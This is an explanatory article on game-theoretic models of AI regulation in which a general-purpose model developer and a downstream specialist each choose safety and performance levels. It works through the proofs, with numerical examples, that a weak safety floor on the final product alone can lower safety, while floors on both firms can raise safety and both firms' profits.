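# Safety and performance as separate attributes in economic models of AI regulation

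## What it means to model AI with separate levels of safety and performance

Economic models of AI regulation are simplified mathematical accounts of how companies respond to rules about artificial intelligence. Many use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some describe an AI system with two numbers, one for its performance, meaning how well it does its job, and one for its safety. Companies choose both numbers, and both cost money to raise. A regulator can set a legal minimum for safety but leaves performance to the companies. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) used a model of this kind to prove that a weak minimum can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

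How far such a result applies to real AI depends on what the safety and performance levels measure and who chooses them.

### From developer to customer

AI products often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. One example is software that summarises doctors' notes, which Laufer uses in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article explaining the research to general readers. A large AI company builds a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. A medical software firm then adapts it to clinical work, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples), and sells the result to hospitals. The research papers call the first company the generalist, G, and the second the domain specialist, D. In plainer terms, they are the developer and the specialist.

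Both firms can make the notes tool safer. The developer decides how to train and test the general model, which safeguards to build in, and what to document. The specialist can validate the tool on clinical material, have people review its summaries, and watch for errors once doctors are using it.

Performance, written α (alpha), is how well the model does its task, which here means how good the summaries are. It can come from general abilities such as reasoning, or from tuning for the particular task. Safety, written β (beta), covers investments that reduce either the probability or the severity of harm, and Laufer and colleagues define harm as probability multiplied by severity. Their examples include filters, research into unsafe uses, and extra training that stops a model from producing harmful text.

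Both numbers start at zero. The developer raises them to α₀ and β₀. The specialist then brings them to α₁ and β₁ in the finished product, and can raise either number but not lower it. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's level to a base camp from which specialists in medicine, law or finance each climb in their own direction, though most of their mathematics deals with a single specialist.

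### Costs, revenue and the safety floor

Each firm pays for what it adds, and each further step costs more than the last. The central paper uses quadratic costs. If a firm adds α of performance and β of safety, its bill is

c_αα α² + c_ββ β² + 2c_αβ αβ

where the c's are fixed numbers that differ between firms. With only one attribute in play, doubling the contribution quadruples the bill. The last term is the interaction cost. When it is positive, safety and performance are dearer to pursue together than apart; when it is negative, they are cheaper together; at zero, neither affects the price of the other. The interaction cost is one source of what AI researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax, the performance lost when someone makes a model safer.

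Customers pay for the finished product, and revenue is r_α α₁ + r_β β₁. The price of safety, r_β, is the extra revenue that one more unit of safety brings. The developer gets a fraction δ (delta) of the revenue, called the revenue share, and the specialist keeps the rest. Each firm considers only its profit, which is its part of the revenue minus its own costs, so an injury to a patient matters to either firm only as far as hospitals will pay to avoid it.

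A regulator can set a safety floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. The developer's floor, θ_G (theta), is the lowest safety level at which it may hand over its model, and the specialist's floor, θ_D, is the lowest level at which it may sell the product. If the regulator sets a floor only for the developer, the finished product still meets that floor, because the specialist cannot lower safety. Any floor is judged against the unregulated level, which is the safety level the firms would choose if there were no floor. Laufer and colleagues call a floor weak when it is at or below that level.

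The game then runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces θ_G and θ_D.
2. The developer either walks away or chooses α₀ and β₀.
3. The specialist, having seen that choice, either walks away or chooses α₁ and β₁.
4. The product earns its revenue and the firms split it.

If either firm drops out, both earn nothing. The regulator has no aims or budget of its own, so it is not really a player, and the floors are set outside the model. Laufer and colleagues mention penalties for firms that miss the floor, but in their equations a firm that stays in the market cannot choose a level below it.

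### Reasoning from the last move

Game theorists predict what the firms will do by backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first. They work out how the specialist would respond to each possible move by the developer, then which move is best for the developer, given that it can foresee the response.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) solves a simpler game that illustrates the method, with performance as the only attribute. Suppose each unit of performance earns 1, the firms split revenue evenly, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. The specialist gets half of what each extra unit earns, so it improves the product until the next small step would cost as much as it brings in, which happens once it has added 0.25. It adds this amount wherever the developer stopped, because it pays only for its own improvements. The developer knows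 this, so it weighs the same revenue and costs and also adds 0.25. The product's final performance is 0.5, and each firm makes 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

A pair of plans like this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each firm's plan is its best choice from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out promises that a firm would not keep. If both firms agreed to add 0.5 instead and did so, each would make 0.25, which is more than 0.1875. But once the developer has put in its 0.5, the specialist can go back to adding 0.25 and make 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this and never makes the larger investment. A safety floor can sometimes serve as a commitment device, a rule that holds both firms to contributions they want but could not credibly promise.

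### Three ways to model an AI system

*Fine-Tuning Games* describes the technology with a single number, which can be read as overall quality, and studies how firms divide money and effort. Laufer and colleagues have the firms bargain over the revenue share before anyone invests, and find that even a firm with the power to dictate the split may give up some revenue. Suppose the developer's costs are twice the specialist's. If the developer kept all the revenue, the specialist would add nothing and the developer would make 0.125. If it kept two-thirds, it would make about 0.167, because the specialist would now have a reason to improve the product. They compare this to Apple's willingness to share app revenue with outside programmers. When there are many possible specialists, they find that each one either contributes, sells the developer's model as it stands, or stays out.

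That paper has no regulator, and adding one would do little for safety because the regulator could only demand more or less quality. It could not ask the medical software firm for a tool that is safer but performs no better. Relabelling the single number as safety would not solve the problem, since a regulator could then demand safety but nobody could work out how much performance the firm would give up to provide it.

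Another approach keeps a single choice, capability (α), and models harm as a function of it, h(α), that rises with α. This suits dangers that are hard to separate from the capability itself. For example, a system that is good at finding vulnerabilities in a hospital's software is also good at finding them for attackers. But in this model a regulator can reduce harm only by reducing or delaying α, so every safety policy is a cap, a slowdown or a ban, and the debate is about how much progress to give up.

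When safety (β) and performance (α) are chosen separately, a regulator has a third option, which is to require more safety and leave performance to the firms. For example, it might require clinical validation and human review of the summaries without specifying how good the summaries must be. Performance may still change, because adding safety makes performance more expensive for a firm with a positive interaction cost. If the interaction cost is zero, a specialist that stays in the market and has to add safety to reach its floor adds exactly as much performance as it would have without the floor.

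Whether a model ties harm to capability or separates them is an assumption about technology that settles part of the policy question in advance. Tying them together builds in the conclusion that more safety must mean less progress. Separating them allows safety to improve with little loss of progress, but it also assumes that if a developer doubles performance (α) and keeps safety (β) fixed, the product is exactly as safe as before. The interaction cost does not fix this, because it changes what firms pay and has no effect on how dangerous a given product is. The assumption may be close enough for a tool that summarises notes, but it is much harder to accept for a general-purpose model that can do more harm simply because it can do more.

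### From one number to two

*Fine-Tuning Games* appeared as a preprint (a paper released before journal review) in August 2023 and in the proceedings of the 2024 ACM Web Conference. In March 2025, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) added safety as a second attribute, along with the floors, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They added safety because a regulator may want to push technology in a direction other than the most profitable one. Pairing safety with performance had a precedent in a 1993 model by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in which a single firm weighs safety against innovation under product liability law.

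The paper's March preprint proved its general results only for a game with safety as the sole attribute, and used computer simulations to find the same effects with two attributes. Bargaining over revenue was also required, and came after the regulator's announcement and before any investment. In the June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues dropped the safety-only game from the main text and proved general results for two attributes. They also made bargaining optional, so the revenue share could instead be fixed in advance.

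They also changed how they described the market. Their example of the most profitable direction was performance in March, but a mixture of performance and safety by June. The change is substantive because the later proofs cover markets in which firms would invest in some safety without any law.

The final version came out on 20 July 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The main theorems are those of the June preprint, and Laufer and colleagues mostly added material to help readers understand them. The PNAS version has the definitions of safety and performance given above, which the preprints lack, and comparisons with American law on internet platforms and gig workers. It also has a section on what such a model is for, where they describe their claims as results about what can happen and say the model is too abstract to guide a choice between, for example, taxes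 and product liability.

### What a single safety number leaves out

In every version of the preprint, the single variable β covers very different concerns about AI. The March 2025 version mentions bias, deceptive or manipulative AI agents and lost jobs, and cites a classification of harms that ranges from physical and psychological injury to damage to civil liberties, political structures and the environment. In the June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues added a division by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

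Defining harm as likelihood times severity loses some information. A one-in-a-hundred chance of one death counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths, since both come to 0.01 expected deaths, but many regulators would treat them very differently. A single number also doesn't show what kind of safety a firm has invested in. A check that catches invented drug doses does nothing about summaries that are less accurate for some groups of patients, or about someone using the underlying model to plan a crime. A firm required to reach a minimum total β could do so with whichever kind of safety is cheapest.

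In the notes tool, it isn't obvious where performance stops and safety begins, because a summary that leaves out an allergy is both bad and dangerous.

Pooling also matters for the backfiring result because the equations treat a unit of safety from the specialist as a perfect replacement for a unit from the developer, so the specialist can always fill a gap if it is willing to pay. But in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer describes an industry where the developer cannot foresee every clinical use and the specialist cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the general model. Some of the developer's safety work may therefore have no substitute further down the chain. The rule that safety never falls once a firm has built it is also doubtful. In a footnote to the June 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that fine-tuning for performance can weaken a model's safeguards,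 especially when the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to alter.

A legal floor is only useful if someone can tell whether a product meets it, and the model assumes this is possible. The specialist sees β₀ exactly, and the regulator can hold both firms to a precise level. But β measures investment in safety, which is at best a rough guide to how often a tool will hurt someone. A hospital buying the notes software would struggle to put a figure on its safety, and the firm selling it might too, because part of that safety was determined inside another company's AI model.

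## How firms choose safety and performance without regulation

Without a safety floor, the safety and performance of the finished product come out of two separate profit calculations, one for each firm.

### Two cost matrices and two profits

Each firm has its own version of the quadratic bill, with its own cost numbers. Laufer and colleagues arrange a firm's three numbers in a cost matrix, a small square table:

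C = [c_αα, c_αβ; c_αβ, c_ββ]

The semicolon separates the matrix's two rows. c_αα sets how quickly performance becomes expensive, and c_ββ does the same for safety. The interaction cost, c_αβ, appears twice in the matrix, so the total cost includes 2c_αβ αβ. The developer's matrix, C₀, and the specialist's, C₁, can differ greatly. For example, a large AI company may find it cheap to train a general model to refuse dangerous requests, while a medical software firm may find it cheap to check summaries against patient records.

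Write a for the performance that the specialist adds (α₁ − α₀) and b for the safety that it adds (β₁ − β₀). The two profits are then:

Developer: δ(r_α α₁ + r_β β₁) − (c_αα α₀² + c_ββ β₀² + 2c_αβ α₀β₀)

Specialist: (1 − δ)(r_α α₁ + r_β β₁) − (c_αα a² + c_ββ b² + 2c_αβ ab)

The c's in the developer's line come from C₀ and those in the specialist's line from C₁.

Revenue in this model is linear, so the tenth unit of safety adds as much revenue as the first, regardless of the product's performance. This simplifies the algebra, but it also implies that a very safe notes tool that cannot summarise anything would still earn money, even though a hospital would be unlikely to buy it.

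### The specialist's choice

By the time the specialist moves, α₀ and β₀ are fixed. It keeps adding performance and safety until one more small step in either would cost as much as it earns. With two attributes, that gives two conditions that must hold together:

(1 − δ)r_α = 2c_αα a + 2c_αβ b

(1 − δ)r_β = 2c_ββ b + 2c_αβ a

On the left is what the specialist earns from one more unit, and on the right is what that unit costs. Solving the pair gives:

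a = (1 − δ)(c_ββ r_α − c_αβ r_β) / 2(c_αα c_ββ − c_αβ²)

b = (1 − δ)(c_αα r_β − c_αβ r_α) / 2(c_αα c_ββ − c_αβ²)

In matrix form both lines collapse into (1 − δ)/2 · C₁⁻¹r, where r is the pair of prices and C₁⁻¹ is the inverse of the specialist's cost matrix. This is the interior solution, the one in which the firm adds some of each attribute. (Anyone checking the proof in the June 2025 preprint should know that Laufer and colleagues give the interaction term the wrong sign in their intermediate derivatives. Their final formulas are correct.)

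If the formula for b or a gives a negative value, the specialist adds none of that attribute, since it cannot remove safety or performance, and improves only the other. If it adds only performance, the amount is (1 − δ)r_α / 2c_αα. If it adds only safety, the amount is (1 − δ)r_β / 2c_ββ. Adding nothing, which Laufer and colleagues also list as a candidate, is never best for a firm that gets some of the revenue and faces positive prices, because a very small improvement costs almost nothing.

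### The developer's choice

As in the game with one attribute, the amount the specialist adds does not depend on how much the developer contributed, so each unit the developer contributes raises the finished product by one unit. The developer therefore faces the same kind of problem as the specialist, with its own costs and its own share. Its interior solution is δ/2 · C₀⁻¹r, and if it invests in only one attribute, it contributes δr_α / 2c_αα of performance or δr_β / 2c_ββ of safety.

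Without regulation, the order of moves therefore makes no difference. The firms would choose the same amounts if they moved at the same time, since neither can influence the other's choice. This result depends on the simple forms of cost and revenue. If hospitals paid more for safety in a more capable tool, for instance, the specialist's best choice would depend on the levels the developer had chosen, and the developer would take this into account.

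The simplest example has unit costs (c_αα and c_ββ are 1 for both firms) and no interaction cost. The price of each attribute is 1, and the firms split revenue evenly (δ = 0.5). An extra unit of either attribute earns the developer 0.5 and costs it twice the amount of that attribute it has already added, so it stops at 0.25 of each. It hands the specialist a model at (0.25, 0.25), with performance written first. The specialist adds the same amounts, and the final product, at (0.5, 0.5), earns 1 in revenue. Each firm receives 0.5, spends 0.0625 on performance and 0.0625 on safety, and makes a profit of 0.375.

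In this market, firms provide as much safety as performance without regulation, but only because customers pay as much for one as for the other. The numbers are illustrative, and Laufer and colleagues did not estimate them from real companies.

### When safety and performance affect each other's cost

Laufer and colleagues call safety and performance complementary when the interaction cost is negative, separable when it is zero, and interfering when it is positive. A check that catches missing allergies in a summary might be complementary, since it makes the summary both better and safer. Logging errors after the tool is on sale might be close to separable, because it doesn't change the model. A filter that blocks talk of lethal doses might interfere by also blocking a legitimate note about an overdose, and the firm would then have to spend more to restore the quality of its summaries.

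Suppose both firms in the example have an interaction cost of 0.5. Each firm adds 0.17 of each attribute instead of 0.25, so the product's final safety and performance both fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Each firm's profit falls from 0.375 to 0.25. If the interaction cost is −0.5 instead, safety and performance both reach 1 and each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

Laufer and colleagues require the interaction cost to stay above −√(c_αα c_ββ), which is −1 with unit costs. Below that, some mixtures of safety and performance would have a negative cost, and a firm could make unlimited profit by adding more of both. Safety and performance levels become very large near the limit. At −0.9, the product in the example would reach 5 on each attribute, so results for strongly complementary attributes depend heavily on the quadratic form of the cost function.

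In the interfering case, equal prices spread the damage evenly between safety and performance, which obscures how uneven it can be when prices differ. The table therefore adds a market in which customers pay 1 for a unit of performance and only 0.3 for a unit of safety, with unit costs and the even split unchanged.

| Price of safety | Interaction cost | Final performance | Final safety | Profit of each firm |
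|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.204 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.192 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

At the lower price of safety, raising the interaction cost from 0 to 0.3 eliminates investment in safety, which customers value less than performance, and leaves performance where it began. Performance falls slightly as the interaction cost rises, then recovers because a firm that has stopped investing in safety no longer incurs that cost.

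### The point at which a firm drops an attribute

In Remark 4.3 of the June 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues state when a firm will invest in both attributes. Its interaction cost must satisfy

c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

where min means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets.

The middle quantity is the bound on c_αβ that keeps investment in safety above zero. A developer that invests only in performance does best at the level δr_α / 2c_αα. Adding a first small unit of safety would bring in δr_β. With no safety in place yet, the only cost of that unit is the extra expense it causes for performance, which is 2c_αβ times the performance level, or δr_α c_αβ / c_αα. The developer adds the unit if the revenue exceeds this cost, which requires c_αβ to be below c_αα r_β / r_α. The same argument with safety and performance swapped gives the last quantity,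 which keeps investment in performance above zero.

The square-root condition ensures that the firm's costs curve upwards in every direction, so that the interior solution is a maximum rather than a saddle point. Any firm that meets the other two conditions also meets this one. The product of the other two quantities is c_αα c_ββ, because the prices cancel, so the smaller of the two can't exceed the square root.

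With unit costs, the test reduces to a comparison of prices. When both prices are 1, a firm invests in both attributes as long as its interaction cost is below 1. When the price of safety is 0.3, the three quantities are 1, 0.3 and 3.33, so the firm stops investing in safety once the interaction cost reaches 0.3. A zero or negative interaction cost always passes the test because all three quantities are positive.

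The revenue share does not appear in the inequality. A firm with a larger share earns more from safety, but it also invests more in performance, which raises the cost of the first unit of safety by the same proportion. Renegotiating the split can therefore change how much safety a firm adds, but not whether it adds any.

The test applies to each firm separately. If the price of safety is still 0.3, and the developer has no interaction cost while the specialist's is 0.5, the developer adds 0.075 of safety and the specialist adds none. All the safety in the finished product then comes from the developer, the firm further from the customer.

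### Why both firms invest too little for their own good

Sharing revenue weakens each firm's incentive to invest, because a firm pays the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the revenue that effort brings in. In the example with unit costs and equal prices, the next unit of safety would bring in 1, with 0.5 going to the developer and 0.5 to the specialist. The developer considers only its own share, so it stops investing when that unit would cost it 0.5. The specialist likewise ignores the developer's share when it decides how much to invest.

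A single company that owned both firms would count the full 1 of revenue from each added unit of safety or performance. It would add 0.5 of each attribute at each stage and bring the product to (1, 1), twice the unregulated level of both. Revenue would be 2 and total costs 1, so each half of the business would make a profit of 0.5 instead of 0.375. Two separate firms wouldn't sustain an agreement to do the same because, as in the game with one attribute, either would gain by adding less while the other kept to the agreement.

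Changing the split does not solve this. If the developer's share rises to 0.8, it adds 0.4 of each attribute and the specialist adds only 0.1. The product stays at (0.5, 0.5), but the firms' combined profit falls from 0.75 to 0.66 because the developer is now doing the most expensive steps. A flat licence fee would be worse, because if the specialist paid a fixed sum and kept all the revenue, the developer would have no reason to add anything.

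The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem in 1982, for teams whose members share what they produce. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which tests his theory on AI agents, summarises his result that when effort is hidden and the team's payments must add up to what it earns, no sharing rule can in general produce the efficient effort. In the example, efficient effort would require each of the two firms to receive the full value of every unit it added, so their shares would have to total 200%.

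*Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) notes that Holmström's obstacle disappears if an employer can pay workers generously for extra output and recover the money through fixed transfers. In the notes tool example, a third party could collect the revenue, pay each firm 1 for every unit of safety or performance in the finished product, and charge each firm a flat fee of 1. Both firms would then add 0.5 of each attribute. The third party would take in 2 in revenue and 2 in fees and pay out 4, so it would break even, and each firm would make a profit of 0.5. The two firms can't arrange this on their own, because each would have to receive the whole revenue.

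The firms might, however, write the effort itself into their contract, because the specialist observes the developer's safety level exactly, unlike in Holmström's setting, where nobody can see how hard a colleague works. The model rules out such contracts by assuming that the firms can agree only on a fixed percentage of revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed revenue share is not the best available contract and leave other kinds to future work. How much the firms underinvest in practice therefore depends on whether a developer can make an enforceable promise about safety, which is difficult if a court can't measure safety.

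The firms also underinvest in performance, for the same reason and, in this example, by the same amount.

### Harm to people outside the market

Even the single owner considers only what customers will pay. Suppose each unit of safety also spares other people harm worth 1, and nobody pays the firms for this benefit. If the benefit is counted, each firm should add 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2. The single owner would choose a total of 1 and the two separate firms a total of 0.5, so a merger would close only a third of the gap between 0.5 and 2.

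In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer and colleagues say that a measure of social welfare would have to weigh the producers, the consumers and other people affected, and they call specifying one an ambitious undertaking. The firms count harm to those other people only if it changes revenue. A hospital that expects to compensate injured patients will pay more for a safer tool, but if a criminal uses the underlying model to defraud someone, the firms' revenue doesn't change unless customers care about the fraud.

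In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), by contrast, the firms that build on a general model want it to be safe because they bear safety-related costs. The model's provider invests in safety because it can then charge these firms higher access fees.

A harm that affects firms' revenue may still not change how much they invest in safety. In the market where customers pay 0.3 for a unit of safety, neither firm invests in safety if both have an interaction cost of 0.5. If fear of lawsuits raises the price that hospitals will pay to 0.5, both firms still invest nothing, because safety is profitable only at prices above 0.5. At a price of 0.6, the finished product has a safety level of about 0.07.

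## What the proofs show about minimum safety standards

Firms that share revenue invest less in safety than would be best even for them. A legal minimum can raise or lower safety, depending on which firm has to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak minimum on the finished product alone can lower safety, and that minimums on both firms, set slightly above the levels they would choose anyway, can raise safety and both firms' profits.

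### How a weak floor backfires

The argument is easiest to follow when the interaction cost is zero, because small changes in safety then leave performance alone. Suppose the regulator sets no floor for the developer and puts the product's floor a small amount, ε (epsilon), below the unregulated level. If neither firm changed its plans, the product would pass. But the developer can now make more money by cutting its own safety by 2ε:

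1. The specialist starts from a model that is 2ε less safe. Its usual contribution would leave the product ε short of the floor.
2. It cannot sell a product below the floor, so it adds ε more than usual. The product ends up exactly on the floor, which is ε below the unregulated level.
3. The developer loses its share of the revenue from ε of safety, which is εδr_β.
4. The developer saves the cost of 2ε of safety. At the unregulated level its last unit of safety cost as much as it earned, δr_β, so the saving is about 2εδr_β.

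The developer is better off by about εδr_β (the exact amount is smaller by 4c_ββε², which is negligible when ε is small). The floor makes the specialist replace half of what the developer cuts. Without the floor, the same cut would have cost the developer 2εδr_β in revenue and gained it nothing.

This shows that one particular cut benefits the developer, but the developer might have a better plan that leaves the product safer. Laufer and colleagues rule this out in the appendix to the June 2025 preprint. Any plan that leaves the product above the floor was already available when there was no floor, and the developer preferred its unregulated plan to all of them. If a plan that puts the product at the floor is better for the developer than the unregulated plan, it is also better than those. The developer's best plan must therefore leave the product at the floor, and so less safe than before.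 A floor at or above the unregulated level can't make the product less safe, since the product has to meet it.

In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but exempts their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants have to inspect the ingredients.

### A floor on the product alone

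In the example with unit costs, equal prices and an even split of revenue, without regulation each firm adds 0.25 of safety, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm makes a profit of 0.375, with 0.1875 from performance and 0.1875 from safety.

Now add a floor of θ on the product. If the developer adds no safety at all, the specialist has to supply the whole of θ, and the developer receives 0.5θ in revenue from safety without paying for any. This beats 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. The response is therefore abrupt:

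- For floors below 0.375, nothing changes. Both firms carry on as before and the product stays at 0.5.
- For floors between 0.375 and 0.5, the developer spends nothing on safety and the product falls from 0.5 to the floor.
- For floors above 0.5, the developer still spends nothing (at least up to 0.75), but the product is safer than it was without regulation.

The developer does no safety work because, once the specialist is only just meeting the minimum standard, that work would bring in no revenue. Each unit the developer added would replace one from the specialist.

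With a safety floor of 0.4, the specialist adds 0.15 more safety than usual, but the developer cuts its own contribution by 0.25, so customers get a less safe product. Only the developer, which the rule doesn't regulate, gains, with its profit rising from 0.375 to 0.3875. The specialist's profit falls to 0.2275 because it spends 0.16 on safety instead of 0.0625 and earns slightly less revenue. The two firms' combined profit falls from 0.75 to 0.615.

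A floor can reduce safety only by a limited amount. When the interaction cost is zero, the range of floors that backfire by lowering safety is at most half as wide as the developer's unregulated contribution to safety. Here that contribution is 0.25, so the product can lose up to 0.125, or a quarter of its safety.

Under stronger floors, the specialist may leave the market because its share of the revenue no longer covers its costs. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist's profit at a floor of θ is 0.1875 + 0.5θ − θ², which reaches zero at a floor of 0.75. Above that, the developer would lose its own revenue if the specialist left, so it adds just enough safety and extra performance to keep the specialist in the market. With a floor of 1, for example, the developer adds about 0.16 of safety and makes a profit of 0.66, while the specialist breaks even. Above a floor of roughly 2.37,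 at least one firm would lose money under any plan, so the product disappears.

### A floor on the developer alone

A minimum safety standard for the developer cannot reduce safety in this model. If the standard is no higher than the level the developer would choose anyway, the developer has no reason to change its plans. If it is higher, the developer has to raise safety to meet it, and the specialist still adds as much safety as it would have without the standard.

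When the developer must meet a safety floor of 0.5 and the specialist has no floor, the product's safety reaches 0.75 and the developer bears the cost. The developer makes 0.3125, less than it would without regulation. The specialist's profit rises to 0.5 because it gets half of the extra revenue without doing any of the extra work. The developer would leave the market if its floor rose above about 0.86.

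A modest floor on the developer can also keep a badly chosen product floor from backfiring. If the developer must add at least 0.1 and the product must reach 0.45, the developer drops from 0.25 to 0.1 and the specialist adds only enough to bring the product to 0.45. This still backfires, so regulating both firms isn't always enough. But the higher the developer's floor, the less it can save by cutting back. In the example, a product floor backfires only if it lies between 0.375 + 2θ_G² and 0.5, where θ_G is the developer's floor. When θ_G reaches 0.25, that range disappears and backfiring becomes impossible. The developer already adds 0.25 without any law, so a floor at that level only stops it from doing less.

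### Floors on both firms

The second result uses floors slightly above the unregulated levels. The developer must add ε more safety than it would have chosen, and the product must be 2ε safer, so the specialist must also add ε more.

With no interaction cost, the developer receives its share of the revenue from both increases, 2εδr_β. It pays for only one of them, at a cost of about εδr_β, so its profit rises by about εδr_β. By the same reasoning, the specialist gains about ε(1 − δ)r_β. Each firm does a little extra work that would not have been worth doing alone, and in return receives its share of the revenue from the other firm's extra work.

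In the example, each firm gains 0.5ε − ε². This gain is largest when ε is 0.25, which gives floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product. Each firm then makes 0.4375 instead of 0.375, and the product is twice as safe. The firms' combined profit of 0.875 is still less than the 1 that a single owner of both would make, because the floors don't change performance, which stays at 0.5.

| Developer's floor | Product's floor | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
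|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| None | 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.6607 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.5000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The firms could accept stricter floors than the ones that suit them best and still do as well as they would without regulation. At floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each firm makes its unregulated profit of 0.375, and the product is three times as safe as the unregulated one. A regulator who also cares about people outside the market might set the floors higher still. If each unit of safety spares other people harm worth 1, the best total level of safety is 2. Floors of 1 and 2 would achieve it, and each firm would still make 0.1875, half its unregulated profit.

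### Why firms might ask for regulation

Laufer and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why firms can gain from losing options. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Without a law, an agreement to add 0.5 of safety each would collapse, because the specialist could go back to 0.25 once the developer had added its 0.5. The specialist would then make a profit of 0.5 and the developer 0.3125. The profits are the same in the table row where only the developer has a floor, so regulating the developer alone has the same result as the broken agreement.

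A floor on both firms works as a commitment device because it prevents the specialist from going back. Laufer and colleagues point out that the firms would even pay for such a rule, up to the amount they gain from it, which is 0.0625 each in the example.

So a company that asks for safety regulation may simply want other firms to be bound to a safety commitment. But the table also gives a reason for caution about such requests. The developer makes 0.4375 when both firms have floors, and 0.6607 when the product must reach the same level of safety but the developer has no floor of its own. A developer that calls for strict rules on AI applications could be asking for rules that leave it unregulated. The specialist does best in the table when only the developer has a floor. Both firms still prefer the joint floors to no regulation.

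### The general theorems

The two arguments so far assume no interaction cost. In Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 of the June 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues extend them to firms whose safety work affects the cost of performance. They write β₀ᴬ for the developer's safety level without regulation and β₁ᴬ for the finished product's, where A stands for anarchy.

**Theorem 6.1 (backfiring).** Suppose both firms satisfy

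c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

Then for some ε > 0, the regime θ_G = 0, θ_D = β₁ᴬ − ε backfires.

This test determines whether a firm invests in both attributes without regulation, so the theorem covers every market in this model where both firms would provide some safety and some performance without a floor. If the firms would provide no safety, a floor cannot backfire because there is no safety to lose.

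The proof again has the developer cut its safety by 2ε, but the specialist's response now has a side effect. When the specialist adds ε more safety, the amount of performance it finds worth adding changes by −(c_αβ / c_αα)ε, where the c's are the specialist's own costs. The developer shares the revenue from performance, so its gain becomes approximately

εδ(r_β − r_α c_αβ / c_αα)

The gain is positive whenever the specialist's interaction cost is below c_αα r_β / r_α, the middle quantity in the test. With unit costs, equal prices and an even split, the gain is 0.5ε when the interaction cost is zero, 0.25ε when it is 0.5, and 0.75ε when it is −0.5.

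The developer is most tempted to cut safety when safety and performance are complementary, although this might seem like the most favourable case for safety. The extra safety that the specialist has to add lowers the specialist's cost of improving performance. The product then performs better, and the developer collects a share of the resulting revenue. When the two attributes interfere, the developer is restrained because any safety gap it leaves reduces its performance revenue.

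The theorem in both the June preprint and the PNAS version by Laufer and colleagues appears to contain a misprint. It sets the floor at β₀ᴬ − ε, just below the developer's level, instead of β₁ᴬ − ε. In the example, that floor would be just below 0.25, which the specialist reaches even if the developer adds nothing, so it would have no effect. The June appendix describes the floor as arbitrarily close to β₁ᴬ, and the argument works at that level. The proof also seems to assign the wrong performance to the developer after its cut, since it uses a multiple of the developer's safety level. Leaving performance where it was before the cut gives the gain above, so the theorem still holds with both corrections.

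**Theorem 6.2 (mutual benefit).** Suppose both firms satisfy the same condition with the interaction cost c_αβ replaced by its absolute value |c_αβ|. Then for some ε > 0, the regime θ_G = β₀ᴬ + ε, θ_D = β₁ᴬ + 2ε raises both firms' profits.

The absolute value makes the bound two-sided, so the theorem leaves out markets where safety and performance are strongly complementary as well as those where they strongly interfere. The reason lies in how the June appendix by Laufer and colleagues handles performance. Higher safety floors change how much performance each firm adds, and these changes could reduce revenue. In the appendix, the firms gain if

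(r_α / r_β)(k₀ − k₁) > −2

where k₀ and k₁ are the ratio c_αβ / c_αα for the developer and the specialist. The two-sided bound keeps each firm's term between −1 and 1, which guarantees the inequality. Laufer and colleagues suggest an economic reading: if the market already rewards firms for pursuing safety and performance together, they may not need a law to hold them to it.

The bound seems stricter than necessary. The appendix treats the firms' extra costs as negligible, although adding ε of safety costs the developer about εδr_β even in the simplest case. It also has the wrong sign on the developer's change in performance. With both errors corrected, the developer's gain is εδ(r_β − r_α k₁) and the specialist's is ε(1 − δ)(r_β − r_α k₀). Both are positive under the one-sided condition of Theorem 6.1.

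A numerical case confirms this, with unit costs, an even split, a price of 1 for performance and 0.3 for safety, and an interaction cost of −0.5 for both firms. Theorem 6.2 does not cover this market, because it requires an interaction cost between −0.3 and 0.3. Without regulation, the product's safety is 0.53 and each firm makes 0.348. With floors of 0.32 and 0.64, each firm makes 0.367. Complementary attributes give firms more reason to invest, but each firm still ignores the revenue its work brings to the other, and a floor can correct for this.

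The developer's gain has the same expression in both theorems. In each case, the developer profits because the law makes the specialist add ε more safety than it would have chosen. The theorems differ in whether the developer's own floor stops it from cutting back on safety at the same time.

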